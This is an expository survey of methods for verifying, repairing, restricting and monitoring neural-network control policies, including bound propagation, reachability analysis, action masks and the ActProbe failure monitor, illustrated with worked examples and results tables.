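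A ReLU whose input can have either sign is harder, because it has a kink at zero. α,β-CROWN, one of the leading verification programs, encloses such a ReLU between two straight lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines for an input between l < 0 and u > 0 as

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x - l) / (u - l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the second step starts from [-0.5, 0.5]. With α = 0, the lines put ReLU(x) between 0 and 0.5x + 0.25. Substituting these into the system's equation puts x' between 0.5x - 0.5 and 0.75x - 0.375, and therefore in [-0.75, 0]. This is again the true range.

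For a network with many layers, the program works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with its lines until only a linear expression in the original input remains. This takes about as long as computing a gradient. The program can also adjust the α slopes to tighten the result.

If the bounds are still too loose, the program splits the input range and bounds each piece separately, which is called branch and bound. Splitting [-0.5, 0.5] at zero removes the kink, because ReLU(x) is 0 on one half and x on the other. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes another option, splitting on whether a particular ReLU's input is positive or negative. The β in the program's name refers to extra variables that include this sign information in the bounds.

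A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces of the input space at once, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving each of 25 inputs once produces about 34 million pieces. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that the underlying problem is NP-hard, so every known method will fail on some networks.

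α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample, then tries a single pass of linear bounds, and starts splitting only if neither settles the question. It reports the property as verified, falsified or, if time runs out, unknown.

### From one step to many

To enclose the states over several steps, the software uses each computed range as the starting set for the next step. Any overestimate in a range carries over and usually grows. The table continues the example with three ways of computing the range of x.

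| Step | True range | Accurate action range, combined with any x | Every part bounded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [-0.5, 0.5] | [-0.5, 0.5] | [-1, 1] |
| 2 | [-0.75, 0] | [-1, 0.25] | [-2, 1.5] |
| 3 | [-0.875, -0.5] | [-1.5, 0.25] | [-3.25, 2.25] |

The system settles towards -1, while the ranges in the last column grow without limit. The third column shows that accurate action bounds are not enough. At the second step the action does lie between 0.5 and 1, but the calculation pairs every action in that range with every x, including an action of 1 with x = -0.5, where the policy outputs 0.5. Linear bounds on the policy and the system together preserve the connection between x and the action, and match the true range at all three steps.

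With more than one state variable, the shape of the enclosure adds further error, known as the wrapping effect. Suppose the system rotates a square of states by 45 degrees per step, and the software encloses the result in an upright square each time. Each new square is about 1.41 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the states are back where they started, but the enclosure is 16 times too wide.

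*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes concrete analysis, which computes a new set of states at each step, from symbolic analysis, which represents several steps at once. Symbolic analysis preserves the connections between steps but makes the calculation larger. Akinwande and colleagues try to speed up symbolic analysis by combining the policy and the system's equations into one large calculation that software like α,β-CROWN can bound. They still describe scalability as the central obstacle in the field.

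Another remedy is to use curved enclosures, such as Taylor models. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) defines a Taylor model as a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. For angles between -0.5 and 0.5 radians, for example, sin θ can be enclosed by the polynomial θ plus the error interval [-0.021, 0.021]. The polynomial expresses how later states depend on the starting state, but the error intervals still grow over long runs. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) combines the two techniques, using linear bounds to enclose the network's action and then Taylor models to enclose the machine's motion until the next action.

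An analyst can sometimes avoid stepping through time by finding a function V that falls at every step, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. For the system x' = 0.95x, V = x² works, because each step reduces it to 0.9025x². If V falls for every state in the region where V is below some limit, a system that starts in that region can never leave it. Li and colleagues show how α,β-CROWN can check such a condition for a neural network, although someone must first supply or train a suitable V.

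### A navigation policy checked one step at a time

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies output bounds to policies trained with reinforcement learning. A simulated wheeled robot must reach a goal in a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. The state has 25 numbers, including 20 laser distance readings, the distance and angle to the goal, and the previous action. The action is a forward speed and a turning speed.

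The policy was trained with a version of TD3 that also limits a safety cost. Every step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle adds 1 to this cost, and coming within 0.4 metres counts as a collision. The training method, VIA, limits the average cost over the worst 10% of episodes. Most methods limit the average over all episodes, which can hide a few very dangerous ones. VIA also gives the policy a 26th input, which tracks how much of a cost budget is left.

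After training, they checked the policy in each state of the recorded runs:

1. A program called POLAR assumes that each input may be off by up to 0.01 and uses Taylor models to bound the two speeds.
2. The check takes the lowest, middle and highest value of each speed, which gives nine combinations.
3. It simulates the robot's motion under each combination until the next action is due.
4. The state passes if none of the nine motions leads to a collision.

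The check took 2.5 seconds per state on average, or about 3.8 minutes per run. The network's hidden layers had only 26 units, to keep POLAR's calculations manageable. The table compares VIA with three of the six other methods tested. RCPO and SAC-Lagrangian both limit the average cost, and TD3 has no cost limit.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | States that passed | States that passed in collision runs |
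|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | 98.3% | 1.7% | 99.1% | 94.4% |
| RCPO | 90.0% | 4.0% | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| TD3 | 76.7% | 15.0% | 98.4% | 85.2% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 64.0% | 36.0% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| VIA on a real robot | 90.0% | 8.0% | 99.2% | 91.0% |

VIA did best in simulation, but the pass rate poorly predicts how often a policy crashes. TD3 had the second-highest pass rate of the seven methods, yet it collided almost four times as often as RCPO. When VIA moved to a real robot, its collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0% while its pass rate hardly changed. He et al. interpret the steady pass rate as a sign that the policy's safety margins carried over to the real robot. The steady rate also means that the check did not detect whatever caused the extra collisions.

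One reason is that the check covers only the next action, so a robot heading for an obstacle passes it until the robot is almost there. Marzari and colleagues call this kind of check step-wise verification, and warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still fail over a long run.

He and colleagues treat a high pass rate in collision runs as an advantage, but the last column can also be interpreted differently. Because these runs ended in a collision, a failed check would have been a correct warning. By that standard, VIA's check flagged only 5.6% of the states in its collision runs, compared with 14.8% for TD3.

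He and colleagues state that only the action bounds are guaranteed, and that the collision test is "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety". The nine combinations are samples, so the robot could still hit something with an untested combination between them. This gap is probably minor, because the bounds were on average only 0.019 metres per second and 0.087 radians per second wide. The budget input is a larger concern, because the check holds it at its starting value. In training the budget changes at every step, and if it also changes when the robot is running, the bounds may not include the actions the policy takes.

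### Working backwards from failure

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) work backwards from the failure states to find every state from which the worst possible sequence of sensing errors would lead to failure within a set time. For an aircraft taxiing on a runway, failure means being 10 metres or more from the centerline, so the safety margin l(x) is 10 minus the distance from the centerline.

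The method computes a value V for each state, which is the smallest margin the system would ever have under the worst errors. With a fixed policy and time divided into steps, the rule is

V(x, t) = min { l(x), min over errors e of V(next state, t + 1) }.

At the final time, V is the margin. The calculation then moves back one step at a time, assuming the most harmful error at each step. A state is safe if its V is above zero. V is a worst case calculated from the system's equations, unlike the critic's value function, which estimates an average return from experience.

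In the taxiing case, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a short formula computes the steering from those estimates. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images and computed V for error limits covering different shares of those errors. They could prove that an aircraft starting on the centerline would stay on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors stayed within limits that covered 99.68% of those observed. With limits covering 99.7%, the same controller was unsafe in the worst case.

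Lin and colleagues' second case is a rover that drives in the dark and becomes less certain of its position over time. Its neural network learned by imitating a planning algorithm rather than from a reward. α,β-CROWN took about 30 minutes to bound the network's action at 100 million combinations of state and time, and computing V then took about 20 seconds. They used the result to work out how long the rover could safely drive from each state before switching on its headlights.

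They also tested how well sampling would have done by simulating 10,000 runs of the original planning algorithm, with random errors, from every state on the grid. The runs missed many unsafe states, and the results had settled after 1,000 runs, so adding more would hardly have helped. Random errors probably tend to cancel out, whereas a crash may require errors that keep pushing the rover in the same direction.

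Lin and colleagues also measured the wrapping effect by comparing their method with NNV 2.0, a program that encloses the states in a simple shape at every step. Both worked backwards from the same obstacle with the same network. NNV's danger region was 1.86 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second, and 3.17 times as large for 2.5 seconds. A car or robot relying on the larger region would have to avoid many safe states.

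Working on a grid avoids this growth, but the grid becomes too large when the state has many variables. With 100 points per variable, three state variables require a million points, and the 25 in the navigation policy's state would require 10⁵⁰.

### Repairing a controller that fails

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a failed safety proof to find where the controller has to change. Retraining the policy may introduce new faults elsewhere, and blocking the last action before a collision may not help, because a car that is already going too fast will crash whatever it does next.

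ReachECO verifies and repairs controllers that divide the states into a finite number of boxes, called cells, and output one fixed action in each. Because the action in a cell is known exactly, only the machine's motion needs an enclosure. ReachECO encloses the reachable states step by step until some of them lead to an unsafe state. It then looks for a different action that avoids the danger. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches for a change that keeps the system safe for two steps, and so on. A cell can have only one action, so ReachECO then chooses actions that satisfy all the repairs together while staying close to the original controller, and repeats the verification.

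Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three simulated tasks. In the first, a car must not hit a slower vehicle ahead. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. In each case the set of reachable states stopped growing, so the proof covers an unlimited number of steps. Another method fine-tuned ordinary ReLU networks on the same task for 200,000 more steps, but none of them became safe in every test run. In the second task, spacecraft docking, ReachECO made all three controllers verifiable. For the one with the most unsafe behaviour, it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

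A failed proof can be hard to interpret, as in the third task, steering a car. The original controller had no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the violation was a rare fault that the runs had missed or resulted only from the loose enclosure. Some of the changes may therefore have been unnecessary for safety, but the proof required them.

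All the tasks have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main challenge. ReachECO works only on controllers built from cells, so it cannot directly repair an ordinary network such as a SAC policy. A repair changes the controller before deployment, unlike a safe action set, which restricts the controller's output while it runs.

### Searching for revealing behaviour

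When a proof isn't feasible, an engineer can still search for violations. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) call this falsification in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, and note that it is good at finding bugs but gives no guarantee.

*Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) presents REACT, which searches more broadly for a small set of starting states that reveals the variety of a policy's behaviour, good or bad. An evolutionary algorithm runs the policy from ten starting states, then changes and recombines them over 40 generations. It favours runs that differ from the others in the states they visit, how much ground they cover, and how certain the policy's actions are.

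This search can expose faults that random starting states miss. In a simple grid world, the agent stood still from some starting positions, and random search did not always find those positions. The grid world has discrete moves, but Altmann and colleagues also tested REACT on a simulated robot arm with continuous actions. They varied the starting position of the arm's gripper for SAC policies from three stages of training.

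Fidelity here measures how much the total rewards varied within a set of runs, not how well one model imitates another. After 50,000 training steps, REACT scored about 0.8 and random starting states about 0.1. After 100,000 steps, the two scored about the same. After 150,000 steps, the policy reached its target reliably and REACT scored no better than random starting states, although its runs covered more of the space around the arm.

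The low score for the final policy could mean that there was little left to find, but the search cannot establish this. Each of the gripper's three coordinates had 512 possible starting values, and REACT tried only a tiny fraction of the roughly 134 million combinations. It also varied only the gripper's starting position and kept the target fixed, so it could not have found faults that occur only when the target is elsewhere.

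### What a proof takes for granted

Akinwande and colleagues define safety over every starting state in a given set, every disturbance within given limits, and every step up to a given horizon. A proof of safety does not apply outside those conditions, which vary widely between the cases.

| Case | Model of the system | Sensor errors | Starting states | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (one-step check) | Wheeled robot, known obstacle map | Up to 0.01 per input | States from recorded runs | One action |
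| Taxiing aircraft | Constant speed of 5 m/s | Limits covering 99.68% of test errors | On the centerline, facing straight ahead | 20 seconds |
| Rover in the dark | Constant speed of 1 m/s, known obstacles | Growing by 0.1 m and 0.02 radians per second | Any state outside the danger region | Up to 5 seconds |
| Following a car | Vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed | None | About 96% of the safe states in the chosen range | Unlimited |

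The last proof covers an unlimited time, but it would not apply if the vehicle ahead braked. Similarly, a proof for the pendulum at one strength of gravity would not cover another. An engineer can cover a range of speeds or gravities in one proof, but this enlarges the enclosure and makes the proof harder to complete.

Limits on sensor error are especially hard to justify for cameras. The taxiing proof uses errors measured on images from a flight simulator, but fog or a dirty lens could cause larger ones. The proof assumes that errors stay within the limits, so checking the calculation would not reveal this problem.

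Even a complete proof does not explain why a policy produces its actions. A program can prove that a network's torque never exceeds 1.8 in some region without showing which inputs matter or why the torque is 1.5 in a particular state. Two networks that rely on different sensors could satisfy the same bound.

A counterexample is more informative because it gives a specific failure to study. Lin and colleagues examined counterexamples for two unsafe versions of the taxiing controller. One steered off the runway because it overcorrected when its position estimate was wrong. The other drifted off because it wrongly estimated that it was pointing straight ahead. They could trace each failure to one of two numbers in the steering formula, as an engineer might trace a failure to a single rule in a small rule-based policy. In a network with thousands of weights, a counterexample would still show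 when the policy fails, but finding the cause would require other methods.

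## Restricting the actions a policy can output

A designer can put a fixed calculation after the network that converts any output into an action permitted in the current state. The action is then guaranteed to be permitted whatever the network's weights, even if it is untrained. By contrast, an attempt to prove that a trained network outputs only permitted actions may fail, and the proof has to be redone after any retraining.

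### A permitted set for one state

Take the system x' = 1.2x + a again, with actions between -1 and 1. Suppose x must stay between -1 and 1 and may change by at most 0.4 per step. At x = -1, the next value is -1.2 + a. An action below 0.2 would take x below -1, and an action above 0.6 would change x by more than 0.4, so the permitted set is [0.2, 0.6]. At x = 0, the permitted set is [-0.4, 0.4].

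With discrete actions, a designer can set the probability of every forbidden action to zero, a technique called action masking. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends this technique to continuous actions with three masks. All three require the set of permitted actions to be convex, meaning that any action on a straight line between two permitted actions is also permitted.

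### Three masks and a projection

The *ray mask* pulls the network's raw output a towards the centre c of the permitted set:

a' = c + [λ'(a) / λ(a)] × (a - c).

Here λ'(a) is the distance from c to the edge of the permitted set in the direction of a, and λ(a) is the distance from c to the edge of the full range in the same direction. In the example, c is 0.4. When a is above c, these distances are 0.2 and 0.6, so the mask shrinks the gap between a and c to a third of its size. When a is below c, they are 0.2 and 1.4, so the mask shrinks the gap to a seventh.

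The *generator mask* is a linear formula,

a' = c + Gz,

where z is the raw output, with every number between -1 and 1. In the example G is 0.2. With several action dimensions, the permitted set has to be a zonotope, a shape such as a hexagon that results from adding line segments together. Each column of the matrix G describes one segment, and the network outputs one number per segment.

The *distributional mask* cuts off the part of the policy's probability density π that lies outside the permitted set and scales up the rest:

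π'(a) = π(a) / Z inside the set, and 0 outside,

where Z is the probability that the original policy would have chosen a permitted action.

Projection, a common alternative to masking, replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one and leaves permitted actions unchanged. The table shows how three of the methods treat the same raw outputs. The distributional mask is missing because it draws a new action instead of converting a given one.

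| Raw output | Ray mask | Generator mask | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| -0.5 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The ray and generator masks keep different outputs different, but they also change actions that were already permitted. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) proposed an earlier mask for permitted boxes that share a centre with the full range. With a single action and a shared centre, the ray and generator masks both reduce to this earlier mask. Here the permitted set is off-centre, so they give different results.

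### Probabilities and gradients

If the raw policy in this state is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, projection outputs exactly 0.2 in about 65.5% of draws, exactly 0.6 in 11.5%, and a value in between in the other 23%. Krasowski and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way explores the boundary of the set far more than its interior.

The distributional mask has a Z of 0.23, so it multiplies the density inside the set by about 4.4. The generator mask squeezes the whole bell curve to a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The ray mask multiplies the density by 7 below the centre and by 3 above it, which leaves a jump at 0.4. Before applying the generator or ray mask, the software has to clip the raw output to the range from -1 to 1, because about 5% of draws fall outside that range and the formulas would turn them into forbidden actions.

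Training methods such as PPO sample an action, estimate how much better it did than the policy's average, and adjust the weights to make it more or less probable. The direction of the adjustment is the gradient of log π(a). The ray mask doesn't change this gradient, because its stretching factors don't depend on the network's weights. The same is true of the generator mask if G is invertible. Otherwise the gradient for the mean μ becomes

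Gᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(a' - c - Gμ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the raw Gaussian.

For the distributional mask, the correct gradient is the gradient of log π(a) minus the gradient of log Z. Stolz and colleagues left out the second term because they could not compute it for zonotopes. In the example, omitting it can reverse the direction of learning. If the policy draws 0.3 and the action turns out well, the first term alone is 1.2, which raises the mean. The full gradient is about -0.32, which lowers the mean and makes 0.3 more likely, because the masked policy's average action is 0.38.

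Projection has a different problem, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. If a deterministic policy moves its raw output from -0.5 to -0.4, the motor still receives 0.2 and the return stays the same. An accurate critic is therefore flat in this region and gives the policy no gradient to follow. Training can also differentiate through the projection, but in this example that gradient is zero too.

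The usual remedy is to add a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the raw and projected actions. With a weight of 1, the penalty for a raw output of -0.5 is 0.49. The penalty restores a direction for adjusting the raw action, but it also changes the training objective, and large weights could make performance much worse in Markgraf and colleagues' pendulum task. With TD3, the version that differentiates through the projection matched or beat the penalty method after a correction was added, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

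### Results on four control tasks

Stolz and colleagues tested their masks with PPO on four simulated tasks:

- In *Seeker*, a point has to reach a goal in a square without hitting a round obstacle in its way. The permitted set excludes collisions and covers 70% of the action space on average.
- In *2D Quadrotor*, two thrusts have to stabilize a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The set contains actions that keep the drone in a region it never has to leave, and covers 28%.
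- *3D Quadrotor* is a similar task with four actions and twelve state variables, and its set covers 25%.
- In *Walker2D*, six joint torques drive a flat, two-legged robot. The set is the same in every state and limits the combined size of the torques, as a weak battery might. It covers about 8%.

The baseline was ordinary PPO with the full action space. A second comparison method, called replacement, swapped every forbidden action for a random permitted one. Stolz and colleagues tuned the settings for each method and trained each one with ten random seeds. The table gives average returns after training.

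| Method | Seeker | 2D Quadrotor | 3D Quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | -71.0 | -0.80 | -1.00 | 1.2 |
| Replacement | -60.2 | -0.25 | -0.68 | 234.9 |
| Ray mask | -20.5 | -0.26 | -0.63 | 1,941.8 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | -0.25 | -0.68 | 1,443.6 |
| Distributional mask | -13.7 | -0.23 | -0.66 | – |

The masked policies started with higher rewards on the first three tasks and needed fewer steps to learn. The baseline learned nothing useful on 3D Quadrotor, and three of its ten runs on 2D Quadrotor never converged. But replacement did about as well as masking on both quadrotor tasks, so the benefit there seems to come from excluding bad actions, whichever method is used.

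The Walker2D comparison makes the masks look better than they are. An episode ended as soon as the baseline broke the power limit, and more than 92% of the action space exceeds it, so the baseline hardly had a chance to walk. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, ordinary PPO scored 2,177.6, slightly more than the ray mask, although only 0.05% of PPO's actions would have been permitted. With the ray mask, the robot walked almost as well while staying within the limit.

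The masks learned in fewer steps but took longer to train. A Seeker run took under 3 minutes for the baseline and 42 to 97 minutes for the masks, mainly because the software had to compute a new permitted set in every state. On Walker2D, where the set is fixed, the generator mask took 33 minutes and the baseline 21. The distributional mask would have needed about 60 hours, because it finds each action by a random walk through the set, so Stolz and colleagues left it out.

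Stolz and colleagues did not test projection. Krasowski and colleagues had earlier compared it with replacement and their simpler box mask on a 2D quadrotor, using five training algorithms. The unrestricted policies violated safety constraints, but all three methods prevented every violation, and replacement earned the highest average reward. This comparison is weak evidence about the newer masks because boxes suit this task badly. When Stolz and colleagues tried to restrict the permitted set to a box, their software often found no solution.

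### Better estimates for truncated policies

Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) address the distributional mask's incomplete gradient and slow sampling in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, first released in November 2025.

They estimate two quantities that the 2024 paper had taken from the uncut bell curve. One is Z, which determines the log-probability of an action and its gradient. The other is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the actions are, which SAC rewards. In the example, doubling the standard deviation raises the uncut curve's entropy by 0.69, but the entropy of the permitted actions can rise by at most 0.02 because they are already spread almost evenly over [0.2, 0.6]. With the uncut curve's entropy, SAC would reward randomness that is absent from the actions sent to the motor.

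Both quantities have exact formulas if the permitted set is a box and the action dimensions are independent. For other convex sets, the method uses a box that fits inside the set, a box that encloses it, or a weighted mix of the two results. To sample an action, it draws from the unrestricted distribution up to 100 times and starts the random walk only if none of the draws is permitted.

Stolz and colleagues trained PPO and SAC ten times on each of three benchmarks: Seeker with several obstacles in two dimensions, the same task in three dimensions, and the 2D quadrotor. On both Seeker tasks, policies that used the uncut curve's values struggled or failed to learn, while those that used the new estimates earned much higher returns. The enclosing box often worked best, even though its estimates of Z were the least accurate in three or more dimensions. Results were less uniform on the quadrotor,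 where the uncut curve's values did slightly better than the new estimates with PPO and a non-box set.

These experiments compare versions of the distributional mask only with each other, so they don't show whether it now beats the ray mask, the generator mask or projection. After training, the method is also close to a projection, because it takes the most probable permitted action. For a Gaussian with mean 0, that action is 0.2, the same as in the projection column above.

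### Does masking make an agent more predictable?

According to the 2024 paper, masking makes an agent more predictable, but the paper's experiments measure reward and computing time, not how well people can predict the agent's actions. The claim is correct in one sense, because an engineer who knows only that x = -1 can tell, without looking at the network, that the action will lie between 0.2 and 0.6.

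Some restrictions narrow down a policy's action more than others. A set that covers 25% of a four-dimensional action space may still leave each dimension about 70% of its range. On Walker2D, the allowed set covers only 8% of the action space, but any single torque can take almost any value between -1 and 1 as long as the others are small.

The mask doesn't explain why the policy outputs one permitted action rather than another, either. At x = -1, an action of 0.2 leaves x unchanged and an action of 0.6 moves it to -0.6. Both are permitted, but a policy that always chose 0.2 there would be safe but useless. To find out why a network outputs one rather than the other, an analyst still needs the methods for explaining unrestricted policies.

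Masking can even make that harder, because the action then depends on both the network and the mask. Under the generator mask, a network that always outputs 0 would produce an action of 0.4 at x = -1 and 0 at x = 0, so the response to x would come entirely from the mask. The raw output may also have no obvious meaning. On Walker2D, the network outputs 36 numbers to set six torques, and many combinations of those numbers give the same torques.

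The policy is guaranteed to output a permitted action, but the action's effect on the machine is guaranteed only as far as the model is accurate. If the true equation were x' = 1.5x + a, the permitted action 0.2 would take x from -1 to -1.3. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that includes every behaviour the real system can show, with limits on all disturbances. Stolz and colleagues tested the masks only in simulation, where the designer knows the equations.

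### Empty, large and slow sets

Allowing for disturbances shrinks the set of permitted actions. If a gust can shift the next x by up to 0.1 in either direction, the permitted actions at x = -1 are [0.3, 0.5]. If the shift can be as large as 0.2, only 0.4 is permitted, and if it can be larger, the set is empty.

Neither the masks nor projection defines what to do when the set of permitted actions is empty. The usual protection is to compute in advance a region of states where at least one permitted action keeps the system inside the region. The quadrotor tasks use such a region. A system that starts inside it always has a permitted action, unless a disturbance exceeds the assumed limits. For a related safeguard that plans several steps ahead, Krasowski and colleagues describe continuing with the last plan that passed the check as a fallback.

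A very large set causes no failure but has little effect. If it covers the whole range from -1 to 1, both formulas return the raw output unchanged, and the engineer learns only the motor's own limits. A tighter set gives the engineer more information and usually speeds up training, but it takes longer to compute.

Requiring the set of allowed actions to be convex can also exclude safe actions. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, any convex set that contains both detours also contains the collision between them. In Seeker, the software draws a line that touches the obstacle and forbids every move across it, including some safe ones. The 2026 method could in principle cover separate regions with boxes, but its benchmarks don't include such a case.

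When the set of permitted actions can't be computed before the machine must act, the only workable option, according to Krasowski and colleagues, is to check the single action the network proposes and switch to a backup controller if that action fails the check. This can be much faster and still keeps the machine safe, but it leaves the engineer no range of permitted actions to inspect beforehand.

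## Detecting failure from planned actions (ActProbe)

Masks and safety proofs both require a model of the machine, which is hard to get for a robot that folds towels or picks up fruit using camera images. An engineer can still run a monitor alongside the policy and stop the robot when a run looks likely to fail. In *ActProbe* (June 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues present a monitor that bases its alarms on the policy's planned actions. They tested it on runs with known outcomes, but Li and Maulik did not systematically test the warning signal in SALSA-RL this way.

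Nearly all the evidence comes from policies trained by imitation. They include the vision-language-action models OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and GR00T, as well as the smaller policies used to test the related monitors STAC, FIPER and PATCH. In the one exception, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T with PPO.

### What overlapping chunks reveal

When a policy outputs action chunks, part of its plan is visible before the robot carries it out. Suppose each chunk contains four actions, and the robot executes two of them before the policy produces a new chunk. The last two actions of the old chunk and the first two of the new one are planned for the same two time steps, so if they differ, the policy has changed its plan.

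ActProbe measures this change by the temporal consistency error,

TCE = Σ ‖aᵢ(old) - aᵢ(new)‖² / [(H - s) D],

where H is the number of actions in a chunk, s is the number executed before the next chunk, D is the number of values in each action, and the sum runs over the H - s moments that both chunks cover. Its other signal is the action chunk magnitude, which is the length of the whole new chunk treated as one long vector:

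ACM = √( Σ ‖aᵢ(new)‖² ).

For example, let each action be a sideways movement in centimetres. The old chunk was (1, 1, 2, 2), and the robot has executed the two 1s. The table shows three possible new chunks.

| New chunk | TCE | ACM |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1, 0) | 0 | 3.0 |
| (-1, -2, -2, -1) | (3² + 4²) / 2 = 12.5 | 3.2 |
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 0 | 8.9 |

The top chunk continues the old plan. The middle chunk reverses direction, which raises the TCE but hardly affects the ACM. The bottom chunk matches the old plan where the two overlap but then makes much larger movements, so only the ACM rises. Huang and colleagues argue that small, smooth motions are typical of normal progress, while oversized corrections often precede failure.

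OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so its chunks never overlap. ActProbe instead compares each of its actions with the previous one. This measures how abruptly the motion changes, not whether the policy has revised a plan.

ActProbe takes the idea of comparing overlapping chunks from STAC, a method introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) for policies that generate actions from random noise. Such a policy may have two good plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right, so consecutive chunks can differ by chance. STAC therefore samples many chunks at each step and compares their distributions over the overlap. ActProbe uses only the one chunk the policy already generates at each step, which is faster but can wrongly flag a harmless switch between good plans as a sign of failure. In a test on π0.5, the single-chunk comparison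 still predicted failure slightly better than repeated sampling.

### From two signals to an alarm

Neither signal has a natural threshold for danger, so Huang and colleagues train a classifier on recorded runs. For each new chunk, it receives the TCE, the ACM and the fraction of the time limit that has passed. An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step, summarizes the run so far. A second small network combines this summary with the three current values and outputs a probability of failure, so the classifier can respond to both gradual drift and sudden jumps. The whole classifier has about 24,000 parameters and adds about 3 milliseconds per chunk.

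The training data record only whether each run succeeded. Every chunk of a failed run gets the label "failure", including early chunks, when the robot may have been doing well. The classifier therefore learns to estimate whether a run will succeed, but not when a failed run went wrong.

The classifier also receives the written instruction, which sets its initial memory. On a group of simulated coffee-making tasks, its AUC (explained below; 50 is chance level) was 82.3 with the correct instruction, 62.8 with no instruction, and 40.0 with an instruction from another group of tasks. The same movements can evidently be normal in one task and a sign of failure in another.

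### Setting the threshold on successful runs

ActProbe keeps the highest failure probability it has output so far in a run and raises an alarm when that probability exceeds a threshold. Huang and colleagues set the threshold with conformal calibration, a statistical method that limits false alarms without assuming a particular distribution of scores.

Suppose we have 19 successful runs that the classifier did not see in training. We record the highest score in each run, sort the 19 values from lowest to highest, and use the 17th as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 18th, 19th or 20th, so the probability of a false alarm is 3/20, or 15%. In general, with n successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of α, the threshold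 is the value at position (n + 1)(1 - α), rounded up. ActProbe's default α is 0.15.

The guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that the order in which the runs occurred carries no information. A new camera position or a different robot would violate this. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. A classifier that output random numbers would satisfy it while catching only about 15% of failures. The 15% false-alarm rate is an average over all successful runs, so an easy task could have almost no false alarms while a difficult one had many.

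Limiting missed failures as well as false alarms requires examples of failure. Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, bound both error rates with a monitor that reads a model's internal layers. They trained it on the part of each run before the failure and released a dataset of 3,180 annotated runs.

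### Scores after a quarter of the run

Huang and colleagues compared monitors by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of failures caught against the share of successful runs wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold varies. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would get 50%, and a perfect monitor 100%. To test early detection, Huang and colleagues used only the highest score in the first quarter of each run.

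The evaluation covers five combinations of model and benchmark, with up to 50 recorded runs per task. The classifier's training data includes other runs of the "seen" tasks but no runs of the "unseen" tasks. RoboCasa is a benchmark of simulated household tasks.

The main competitor was the monitor from *SAFE* (2025), which uses a model's hidden states, the activations in its last layer. SAFE-MLP scores each step separately and adds up the scores, and SAFE-LSTM has a memory like ActProbe's. STAC-Single measures how much single overlapping chunks differ.

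| Model and benchmark | Tasks | ActProbe | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | STAC-Single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | seen | 80.1 | 78.2 | 77.3 | 65.3 |
| π0, LIBERO | unseen | 71.4 | 59.2 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | seen | 76.3 | 75.7 | 80.9 | – |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | unseen | 73.8 | 55.9 | 67.9 | – |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | seen | 77.4 | 70.9 | 74.2 | 73.6 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | unseen | 76.3 | 61.3 | 61.5 | 73.8 |
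| π0.5, RoboCasa, single-stage | seen | 70.0 | 74.9 | 73.7 | 62.3 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, single-stage | unseen | 73.8 | 73.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
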